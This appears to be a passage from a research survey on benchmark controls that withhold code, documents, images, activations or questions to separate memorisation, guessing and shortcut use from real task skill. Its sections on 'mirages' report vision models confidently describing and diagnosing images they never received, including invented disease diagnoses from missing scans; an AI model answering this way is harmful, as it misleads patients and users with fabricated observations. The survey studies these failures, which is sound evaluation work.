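*The SWE-Bench Illusion* also tests whether models can reproduce the corrected function from the issue and the current file. How closely the output matches is ambiguous evidence of memory too, as Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker*. A model may produce a close match by inferring the same fix from the issue, and a model that remembers the logic of the fix may write it differently and so not match closely.

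Wu and colleagues therefore look for signs that a model had the opportunity to memorise a fix. They judge whether its training data included a repository by asking the model to continue distinctive snippets that recur there. Then they check whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. Many fixes pass this second check because developers rarely undo them and training sets tend to include recent copies of a project.

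When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that met both conditions, the success rates of the ten leading submissions on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 50% to below 40%. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which they attribute to newer models being better at unfamiliar problems. The removed tasks may also have been easier, which could explain some of the fall, since a fix that survives for years may be simpler than one that is soon rewritten.

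Their trend seems at odds with OpenAI's announcement of 23 February 2026, which recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified because the older benchmark was increasingly contaminated. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that models from three companies (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) could recite some of the original fixes from memory. But a model that remembers a fix may also be able to work it out. If newer models can do both more often, contamination could rise while its effect on scores falls.

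OpenAI's other reason was faulty tasks. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. According to a summary by Useful Machines, it found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Remembering the original fix helps most on such tasks, so the last few points on a nearly saturated benchmark may depend more on memory than the rest of the score does.

The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, soon had similar problems. OpenAI reports that pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If that holds for the public tasks, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The pass rate doesn't show whether the model guessed unstated requirements, remembered them, or passed because the faults made the tasks easier.

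### Documents withheld

Researchers usually test whether questions depend on their documents by withholding the passage or report each question is based on. Xia did this with five open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Two of the sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, contain questions that require several facts, mostly from Wikipedia. A program generated the third set, including its documents, so those documents could not have been in any model's training data.

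Each model answered every question under four conditions, giving 18,000 answers in all. It received no document, the full text, three extracts chosen by a keyword search, or only the passages that contain the answer. The last is the reference condition used to calculate recovered advantage. The F1 scores, averaged over the five models, were:

| Questions | No document | Full text | Search extracts | Supporting passages only |
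|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (200) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (500) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic documents (200) | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On the two real sets, the models' scores without the document were between two-fifths and half of their scores with the full text. The 0.70 on HotpotQA, taken alone, would therefore overstate how much the document helped. These models are small, and larger ones that store more of Wikipedia's content would probably keep a bigger share of their score without the document.

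Documents can be public and still leave little trace in a model's answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested twelve models on United Nations reports in the organisation's six official languages. Accuracy on four-option questions about single paragraphs averaged 0.73 with the report and 0.31 without it. Since guessing alone would score 0.25, the share of above-chance accuracy that remained was:

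retention = (0.31 − 0.25) / (0.73 − 0.25) ≈ 0.13

Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends largely on the text the models receive, which is fair for these questions. They did not run the same control on their other tasks, and at least one of those looks easier to guess. One question that spans two paragraphs asks what quality the UN's initiatives show in their approach to achieving goals, with innovation, independence, collaboration and competition as the options. Many people would choose collaboration without opening the report. The models averaged 73% on both types of question, but the text may well raise scores less on the two-paragraph questions.

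### Which questions survive

Questions about widely known facts are the most likely to remain answerable when the documents are withheld. Without the UN reports, the models still knew that the target date for malaria was 2030, and they recognised the designation of a famous UN document. They failed on details specific to one report. When asked what year an initiative on strategic guidance began, they chose 2030 instead of 2016, and 2030 is the year in the name of the UN's well-known development agenda. When asked how many obstacles a report described, they chose "many" instead of "two". General knowledge can therefore lower a model's accuracy below chance when a wrong option sounds more familiar than the right one.

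Models also do well on comparison questions without the documents. If a question asks which of two named films came out first, a model that picks one at random will be right half the time. The HotpotQA groups that Xia marked as invalid for recovered advantage consisted entirely of comparison questions, and the three main models scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on them without any document. But the groups had only 13 to 16 questions per model and were defined in a way that favours questions the model did well on without help, so luck probably explains some of those scores.

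In *Code-QA-Bench*, models without the repository scored highest on questions that begin with "why", at 0.536, compared with 0.479 for "where" questions. Zhang and colleagues infer that models are most likely to have memorised the reasons for a design. We would also expect this gap if models had memorised nothing, because the reasons for good engineering decisions are often predictable, while a function could be in any file. *Beyond Code Snippets* describes a similar pattern in Stack Overflow questions, based on an informal reading of the results. Models did well when asked to explain a concept or a common programming interface, and badly when the answer depended on a particular system's configuration.

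### Judging whether a question needs its source

An easier check is to ask a judge whether a question can be answered without its source. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) did this for multiple-choice questions about wine, each based on a fact from a source such as a government register or a journal. In a sample of 50 questions, a panel of three language models judged about 83% answerable without the source, but the human figure was about 12%. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right, so the 12% presumably counts the questions that a reviewer felt able to answer. The models' judgments agreed with the human ones no more often than expected by chance.

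Khudov concludes that the panel overestimated how many questions general knowledge could answer. Yet sixteen model configurations then answered all 3,266 questions without sources and scored between 53% and 83.6%. The panel's estimate seems about right for leading models, and the reviewers may have been right about what they could answer themselves. A question-only baseline has to be measured on the model under test, because people and other models have different priors.

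Khudov also reports a gap of 32.6 points between "closed-book" and "source-grounded" performance, but this does not measure lift, because no model received a source in either case. The gap is the difference between scores on the 1,601 questions that the panel had flagged as answerable and scores on the other 1,665. Some gap was almost inevitable, because the panel flagged questions that its own models could solve, and those models or closely related ones were among those tested. Answering without a source is the main task in a test of wine knowledge, so a high score without one is not a concern.

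### Separating memory from inference

The wording of an answer often does not show whether a model remembered it or worked it out. *Beyond Code Snippets* treats answers that closely follow the accepted Stack Overflow reply as signs of memorization. In one, about the database library Ebean, the model advised replacing Java's primitive type `int` with the class `Integer`. The model may have seen that reply, but many Java programmers would give the same advice.

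Training cut-offs allow a better test, because a model cannot have been trained on a discussion held after its training data ends. *Beyond Code Snippets* compared questions posted before and after the cut-offs of two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with language models grading the answers from 1 to 10. Without access to the code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 6.59 on the earlier questions to 5.44 on the later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97. If the two groups of questions were equally difficult, the fall of about one point would estimate the contribution of memorized discussions. The rest of the score would come from general knowledge, inference, and whatever the models had learned about the projects themselves.

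However, the earlier and later questions may not have been equally difficult. If scores fell only because the model had not memorized the later material, access to the repository should have helped more on the later questions and so reduced the fall. For Claude, retrieving code added 0.41 points on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, so the fall was slightly larger with the repository (1.32 points) than without it (1.15). The retrieved code may seldom have contained the answers, or the later questions may have been harder. Testing both conditions on both sides of the cut-off exposed this problem, which the question-only scores alone would not have shown.

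A cut-off test also needs a continual supply of new questions, because each new model has a later cut-off. Even a question posted last week may have an old answer, since it may concern code that has not changed in ten years.

A model cannot answer questions about synthetic documents from memory. If it still answers correctly without the documents, the likely causes are general knowledge, luck or a shortcut in the questions. Xia's models scored almost zero, which suggests that none of these helped much. A low baseline also makes reading failures easier to detect, because a model that overlooks an invented fact loses points, whereas it may already know a fact about a famous person. In a larger synthetic test, three models recovered between 79% and almost 100% of the available advantage from texts of about 4,000 tokens, but only about 16% from texts of 32,000. In the longest texts, they did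 well mainly when the evidence was in the final tenth.

The drawback of invented documents is that they may test a different skill from real ones. On Xia's synthetic set, every model did better with search extracts than with the full text. On both Wikipedia-based sets, every model did worse with the extracts, apparently because a keyword search can easily miss one of the several passages a question requires. A developer who used only synthetic documents, to rule out answers from memory, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method works better on the Wikipedia questions.

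## Images and model activations withheld

A question about a missing image usually refers to something the model cannot see, such as "the boat on the left", whereas a question about a missing document still reads as an ordinary question. When the image is missing, some models decline to answer, some return an empty response, some guess, and some describe an image they were not given. A question-only score on an image benchmark therefore depends on how the model responds to the missing image as well as on its knowledge.

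### An early audit of image benchmarks

Developers usually build a vision-language model by taking a finished language model and training it further on images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the study that introduced MMStar, scored each vision-language model with images (S_v) and without them (S_wv), and also scored the underlying language model on the text alone (S_t). The study's name for the lift, S_v − S_wv, is multi-modal gain. Its other measure is:

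multi-modal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

Multi-modal leakage measures how much training on images improved a model's score when the test images are withheld. A positive value could mean that the training data included the test questions. Sphinx-X-MoE, for example, scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without them, while its underlying language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. Its leakage was therefore 17.9 points, and its multi-modal gain, the improvement from seeing the images, was 1.2 points.

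About half of that leakage may have arisen because Mixtral was given no worked examples in this comparison. With two examples, which made refusals and badly formatted answers less common, it scored 35.1%, and the leakage fell to 8.5 points. Across the study's six benchmarks, the same change reduced Sphinx's average leakage from 14.2 points to 5.0. Training on images also teaches a model what kind of answer these questions call for, so a higher score without images does not prove that the model had seen the test.

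The study has stronger evidence against the benchmarks themselves. Eight language models answered the questions from text alone, and at least six of them were right on 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. If the models had guessed among four options, at least six would have been right on fewer than 1 question in 200. Some questions, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contained their own answers.

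To build MMStar, the researchers pooled 22,401 questions from six benchmarks and discarded any that more than two of the eight models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. Lucky guesses by the models would alone have removed about a third of sound four-option questions, but a designer with so many to choose from can accept that loss.

On the finished benchmark, chance was 24.6%, and the language models scored close to it or well below it. A score below chance without images inflates the gain from adding them. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with images and 13.5% without them, presumably because it often declined to answer, so its gain was 43.6 points. InternLM-XComposer2 scored 55.4% and 27.3%, a gain of 28.1 points. The two models scored almost the same with images, so most of the difference in gain came from their scores without images. If GPT-4V had guessed at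 random when it had no images, its gain would have been 32.5 points.

### When one correct model is enough

MMStar's designers discarded a question if more than two of eight models answered it correctly without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule, flagging any question that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. It tested 4,751 questions from ten sources, ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents and video frames, and flagged 2,190 of them (46%).

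That figure sounds alarming, but every added model is another chance to guess correctly. If n models guess independently among k options, the chance that at least one is right is:

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

With four options, this is 25% for one model and 76% for five. Ahmed and colleagues calculated what guessing would produce for each format:

| Format | Questions | At least one model right | Expected from guessing |
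|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2,280 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no | 536 | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open-ended | 1,935 | 17.5% | No chance level |

For the first two formats, the models did worse than five independent guessers would have. They sometimes declined to answer, and models with similar training tend to choose the same wrong option. These counts therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the questions need their images. The 17.5% (about 340 questions) is more informative, because a model is unlikely to guess correctly when it has to write the answer itself.

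Average accuracy is more useful than the count of flagged questions, since adding models does not inflate it. These are the averages for five of the ten sources:

| Source | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 34% | 88% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% |
| Medical examination questions (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% |

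The models clearly needed the documents. They gained very little from the microscopy and examination images, either because the text was sufficient or because they could not interpret the images.

### Empty replies

Averages like these depend on how the evaluator handles empty replies. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions when the image was withheld and to 38% when it was provided. Most of the models were limited to 128 tokens per reply. A reasoning model can use up that many tokens before it starts its answer, which may explain the empty replies.

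Counting empty replies as wrong would cap GPT-5.5's accuracy at 21% without images and 62% with them. Even if every reply were correct in both conditions, the model would appear to gain about 40 points from the images. Ahmed and colleagues instead calculated the gain only on questions with a usable reply in both conditions, but that left 805 of the 4,751 questions for GPT-5.5. Those 805 are not a random sample, and may well be the questions that required the least reasoning.

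Neither treatment fixes the comparison, and rerunning the model with a higher limit would be better than either. Ahmed and colleagues did separate empty replies from explicit refusals, which matters because a refusal can be the right response to a missing image, while an empty reply is probably a technical failure.

### Repeated blind trials

Running one model several times shows how consistently it passes each task, which a single run of several models can't show. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the images and videos. In that condition, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three.

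An average of 6.6% over three attempts means about 103 passes in total. These came from 67 tasks, 4 of which were passed three times, so about 28 must have been passed twice and 35 once. If the model had answered two-way questions by coin toss and passed 67 of them at least once, it would have passed about 29 once, 29 twice and 10 three times. The real results are no more consistent than coin tosses, so memorization isn't needed to explain even the 4 tasks passed on every attempt.

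If the model had memorised the answers, or if the questions gave them away, it should have passed the same tasks repeatedly, but this inference can fail in both directions. One question asked what process had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". The model answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow, which the wording strongly suggests, yet it failed on at least one of the other two attempts. Conversely, a model that always answers "no" will pass the same yes-or-no questions every time without having memorised anything, so although repeated trials can identify luck, they don't explain why a model passes consistently.

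The 6.6% may also be a little low because the model was instructed not to guess in the blind run if it lacked information. But the tasks required free-text answers, so guessing would probably not have closed much of the 47-point gap.

A low blind score can also mislead, because the model may do little better when it sees the images. *SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,071 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed through smart glasses. GPT-5.2 scored 31.3% from the questions alone and 41.0% with the videos, while always choosing the most common answer would score 29.6%. On the largest group of questions, which asked about the wearer's position relative to an earlier viewpoint, GPT-5.2 scored 23.0% without the video and 25.8% with it, while random guessing would score 25.9%. The blind score on these questions shows that their wording gave few clues to the answers, but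 the model evidently could not use the footage either.

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a written caption in place of each video, which resembles a specification-only baseline. The score was again 31.3%. A general description of a scene evidently leaves out most of the spatial detail needed to answer the questions.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

If a model given no image neither declines to answer nor admits to guessing, its reply can look exactly like one based on an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage" for a reply that describes visual details the model never received and expresses no doubt about them. They asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. Every model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the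 kind evaluators often use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a non-existent brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, repeating each request 200 times. The model sometimes reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often reported a disease, with heart attacks and melanoma among the diagnoses. A failed upload could therefore produce an urgent diagnosis instead of an error message.

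The wording of a question often leads a model to answer without using the image. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model had to say what structure a "large hypodense mass" (an area that looks dark on a scan) was coming from. It named the pituitary gland both when the image was blank and when it was unrelated to the question.

Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy on average without images. Medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range. These figures are not corrected for chance. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has only yes-or-no questions in this test, so guessing alone would preserve a large share of the score.

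Separate counts from the same paper give a more varied picture. The last column covers only the questions that none of the three models answered correctly without images:

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
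| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |

The paper states that every model's blind score exceeded its gain from images on every benchmark. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 37 points on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM. They also help to interpret the tiny gains that Ahmed and colleagues found on samples of the same two benchmarks. The images contain useful information, but weaker models, or those with tight limits on their replies, may not have been able to use it.

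The last column shows scores after B-Clean, a procedure that removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions and 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000. With five options and three models, lucky guesses alone would lead it to remove about half the questions. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions is below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the procedure keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. A model that relies on the wording will do badly on these questions even when it is given the image. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

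A text-only language model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test, it beat every leading vision-language model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is not quite fair to the other models, because this one could learn the benchmark's patterns from about 573,000 training questions, but it shows that a model can rank first without seeing an X-ray.

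### Telling the model that the image is missing

Evaluators often tell a model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate with this instruction than when the missing image went unmentioned, on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, the model did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in 5, and equally well in 2.

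One proposed explanation is that a model that behaves as though it has an image can use hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when guessing openly. This is possible, but the instruction to guess also told the model that the image was missing, so either could account for the difference. A prompt that asks for a best guess in both conditions, without mentioning the image, would separate the two. Until someone runs that comparison, the safest course is to try both prompts and treat the higher score as the baseline.

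Training can affect blind scores even more. Ahmed and colleagues argue that models produce mirages because their training rarely includes questions with missing or mismatched images, so they don't learn to decline. The researchers trained ten models to decline, using blank and unrelated images. Mirage rates on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, although the models also declined some questions with valid images. This training improves safety but makes the question-only baseline less useful. A model that reliably declines will score close to zero without the image, regardless of how many answers it could have guessed, so its lift will be almost as large as its score with the image.

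It is even harder to tell whether a model used the image for one particular reply. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels a reply to a real image as mirage-like by comparing it with the model's reply when the image is absent. The paper treats the label as a proxy because the output alone cannot show whether the model used the image. The two replies could also match because the model used the image and the image showed what the model would have guessed without it.

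### Questions rewritten to need the image

A designer can respond to a high blind score by rewriting the questions, which preserves topics that filtering would lose. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from the draft questions for their Polish benchmark, then reworded or removed any questions that models could still answer.

To test the effect of wording directly, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept 540 images fixed and varied the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. Three drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and the fourth came from the image alone. Six small open-weight models then answered all of them with and without the images:

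| Questions | With image | Without image | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% to 69% | 5% to 9% | 34 to 61 |
| Written from the image alone | 10% to 42% | 2% to 4% | 7 to 38 |

Without the image, the models lost 34 to 61 points on the original questions and an average of 16 to 45 points across the four new versions, which were written to require the image. The lift from the image was smaller on the new questions because they were harder, so the models had less accuracy to lose. Phi-4 Multimodal, for instance, scored 10% with the image on the questions written from the image alone, so its lift could not exceed 10 points however much those questions depended on the image. A large lift is possible only when a model can answer the questions once it has the artifact.

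The blind scores of 5% to 9% on the original questions are surprisingly low. The questions came from 21 public benchmarks, including ScienceQA and AI2D, on which small vision-language models in the MMStar study scored roughly 50% to 70% without images. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. The low-scoring models must therefore have answered without options or often declined to answer, and frequent refusals would hide any help from the wording.

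Singla and colleagues did not run the blind test on the proprietary models because of the cost. Those models have more general knowledge and might have kept more of their accuracy on it. Human reviewers had to correct 43% of the reference answers for the questions written from the image alone, so some of the difficulty was in producing a sound question.

### Filtering video questions for training

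*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could answer 40% to 60% of the questions in three common video benchmarks without the video or its subtitles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2% on one of them, VideoMME. Chance is 25%, so the usual correction for guessing gives about 44%. VideoMME's designers had already removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer from text, but later models can answer more of the remaining ones. This kind of filtering can also improve training data.

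Some correct answers were mirages that happened to be true. A model asked what the cat in a video was doing could answer that it was grooming itself, based on what cats typically do. Other questions needed only common sense, such as what a person descending a cliff relied on for support (a rope).

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a popular training set of 263,071 image and video questions. They gave each question to GPT-5-mini without the visuals and kept the 181,710 (69.1%) that it got wrong. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on those questions. It scored up to 6.2 points higher than when trained on the full set.

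The improvement over the base model was smaller. With 16 frames from each video, training on the filtered data raised the average over the three benchmarks from 54.6% to 56.8%. Video-R1, an earlier model trained from the same base model on the unfiltered collection, averaged 52.0%, below the base model itself. Video-R1's training method was different, but the comparison suggests that filtering helped partly by removing examples that made the model worse.

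The filter was supposed to make the model rely more on the videos. If it did, accuracy should have improved most on benchmark questions that require the video. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on those questions and 2.2 points on all questions, so the model may have become better at answering questions in general. Testing the trained model without the videos would show whether they now raise its accuracy by more than they did before.

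### Putting activations into words

A similar control applies when the artifact is a set of activations. In activation verbalisation, researchers take activations from a target model and have a second model, the verbaliser, answer questions about them in ordinary language. They hope the answers will describe something inside the target that its input text does not show. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether the answers do this.

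One baseline withholds the activations and gives a language model the text that the target model had read. This baseline matched or beat the verbalisation methods on a group of datasets for extracting features from activations. If the text mentions Paris and the question asks which country the city is in, any capable model could answer "France" from the text. The same answer from a verbaliser therefore doesn't show that it got the information from the activations.

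Even when the input text is withheld, a verbaliser could recover it from the target model's activations and then answer from its own knowledge, without learning anything specific to the target. To test this, the study trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then put the questions to a language model that had only the reconstruction. If the language model's answers are about as good as the verbaliser's, the activations preserve the text well enough to explain the verbaliser's success.

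The target and the verbaliser in this experiment were both versions of Llama 3, so they also shared most of their general knowledge. A more demanding test would use facts found only in the target's training data. Researchers could train the target on invented details about a fictional person, give it a text containing only her name, and ask the verbaliser where she was born. The baseline could then do no better than chance, so a verbaliser that answered such questions reliably would have to get the details from the activations.

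## Answer options without the question

A question-only baseline usually keeps the answer options. To see how much they contribute, researchers remove the question too. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions without the artifact and 45% with only the options. The 45% is 20 points above the 25% expected by chance. The options may contribute fewer than 20 points to the 70% score, because a model that can also read the question may answer some of the same items from knowledge.

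### Clues in a set of options

WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge* gives an example from an AI system that writes assessments. A student tells a teacher about being hit with a belt, and the item asks what the teacher should do first:

- promise to keep the matter private until the student is ready to say more
- report it immediately through the school's mandated reporting process (correct)
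- question the student and confirm the injury before reporting it

The correct option stands out even without the question, because both other options delay the report. It is also the most specific, since only it names an official procedure. Length is a weaker clue, because in the original wording the correct option is the longest by a few characters but has the fewest words. A reader can also roughly infer the question from the options, which mention a student, an injury and a duty to report.

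A test-taker who picks the correct option because it sounds official shows no knowledge of child protection, but one who infers the question from the options and knows that teachers must report suspected abuse shows the knowledge the item should test. Most of the disagreement about choices-only scores is about which of these a model is doing.

WGU Labs gave 12 technology students 20 three-option items each, on nursing or elementary education, with the question removed from half of the items. The students averaged 67.1% over all the items, where guessing would average 33.3%, and did nearly as well without the question as with it. This suggests that they could often pick the right answer from the options alone, though the sample is tiny and a few students rated their knowledge of the subject quite highly. The small gap is also weak evidence about experts, who would get more from the question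 than someone who knows nothing about the subject.

A choices-only test misses clues that depend on both the question and the options. For example, one of the WGU Labs questions ended in "an", and only the correct option began with a vowel.

### Language models without the question

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues were the first to show that prompted language models could do well when given only the answer options. They tested four open models on ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday description). The prompts included 5 to 25 worked examples. LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above always choosing the most common answer, which was the largest margin in the study. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal which ending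 is correct.

They also trained a smaller model, T5, on the options. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. The prompted models' success on ARC therefore probably came from pretraining rather than from patterns specific to the dataset.

Three further experiments tested how the models might be choosing correct answers without the question. The check for memorisation, which replaced every option with the correct one, found almost no evidence of it, and versions with blank options or no options gave the same result. But these prompts could not detect whether a model had memorised a particular set of four options, because they removed the set.

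The second experiment tested whether some options simply look correct. The models labeled each option separately as true or false, and their scores were calculated as if they then guessed among the options they had labeled true. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, so they seem to have compared the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time.

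In the third, the model inferred the missing question and then answered it. Given the options carbon deposits, volcanic materials, strike-slip faults and bowl-shaped craters, LLaMA wrote a question about the results of an asteroid impact and chose the craters. The original question was how scientists identify possible impact sites. On ARC and MMLU, this two-step method was about as accurate as answering directly. Substituting a random question from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, so the inferred questions were useful.

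The researchers then read 50 ARC items that LLaMA had answered correctly. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the inferred question. Of those 43 inferred questions, 42% tested the same knowledge as the original, but none repeated its wording. In a separate sample of 100 items, 28 inferred questions matched the original. If a model recovered the question on 28% of four-option items, answered those correctly and guessed on the rest, it would score 46%, so inferring the question could by itself raise a score well above the 25% expected from chance.

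Models can also infer the wrong question, sometimes while still choosing the correct answer. Given the options aluminium, copper, plastic and water, LLaMA inferred a question about the best conductor of electricity and chose copper, but the original question asked which was least likely to conduct. Given rocks, water, frogs and soil, Falcon, another of the models, inferred a question about which was a nonliving part of an ecosystem and chose rocks. The original question asked which gives small fish shelter, so rocks was correct, although water and soil fit Falcon's question equally well.

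### The case for flawed items

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat a model's success at answering from the options alone as evidence against the multiple-choice format. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items. The last column below shows their results after the usual correction for guessing.

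| Benchmark | Chance | Options alone, after training | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder and has ten options per question instead of four, which makes a random guess less likely to be right. A language model wrote the extra wrong options, and presumably they had a style that the trained model could recognise. Without training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

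TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has the clearest shortcut. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a short sequence of simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, accepts the criticism and explains that many reference answers were written as paraphrases of one another for grading free text. The correct option therefore stands out when several wrong ones have nearly the same meaning.

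The new version of TruthfulQA has one correct and one wrong option, which rules out that trick, but Chandak and colleagues' model scored 83% on this version. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of surface clues in benchmark answers, had to discard 314 of TruthfulQA's 790 answer pairs before such clues became nearly useless. It found that in HaluEval, another benchmark, the clue was answer length.

A rule that picks the odd option out cannot infer the missing question from the options, so its success is good evidence that the items contain shortcuts. That success is much weaker evidence about how a capable language model answers the items.

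### What reasoning models write down

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for better evidence in models' written reasoning. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Given only the answer options, every model beat random guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC.

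Letting the models reason before answering raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark when the question was included (the paper's introduction gives 27), but in only 15 when it was not. Longer reasoning added little more, so the models were not gradually working out the answers from the options.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better with the question than without it. On Super GPQA, three of them scored about the same in both conditions when they answered without reasoning, and reasoning widened the gap. The small gap could mean that they relied on the options even when they had the question, or that the questions were too hard for them to answer without reasoning.

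The researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC by strategy. Half the traces led to correct answers and half to wrong ones. In some, the model relied on a shallow clue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false options, noticed what several options had in common, or tried to infer the question. Shallow clues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers than in those that led to correct ones. When a model inferred a question and answered correctly, the inferred question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

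These results count against the view that choices-only success is mostly trickery. But the 83% doesn't show that the inferred question led to the answer. A model could choose the craters because they are the odd option out and then think of a question that craters would answer. Its question would often match the original, since both have the same answer. The 2024 experiment is stronger evidence that the inferred question helps, because the model had to write the question first and did worse when given a random one.

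Traces also may not reflect how a model reached its answer. These traces passed three checks. The models mostly kept the same answers when they reasoned, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned clues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicated options. The researchers call this soft evidence, which seems right.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) extends the test to reading comprehension by removing both the passage and the question, leaving only the options. Commercial models still beat the majority baseline on five benchmarks. Their accuracy was similar whether they answered directly, eliminated options one by one, or invented a passage to justify an option. The study concludes that the models were reasoning and not just exploiting flaws. However, two methods can have similar accuracy but succeed on different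 questions. In the 2024 study, there was only moderate agreement between the items models got right by inferring the question and those they got right by answering directly.

A model can also use legitimate knowledge to answer a flawed item. In one ARC question about how a mouse's skin cell resembles an amoeba, the options are that both need energy, have cell walls, move with pseudopodia or consume carbon dioxide. A model that knows some biology can pick the first because it is the only true statement, which makes the question almost unnecessary. The item might satisfy a teacher, but it would not suit someone measuring whether a model reads its input.

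### Remembered options

Besides inference and shortcuts, another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test items were in the models' training data. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) blame contamination in *Does Question Really Matter?*, after testing 17 open models on six benchmarks. One, InternLM-2.5-7B, scored 74.9% on HellaSwag from the options alone, compared with 89.2% with the question.

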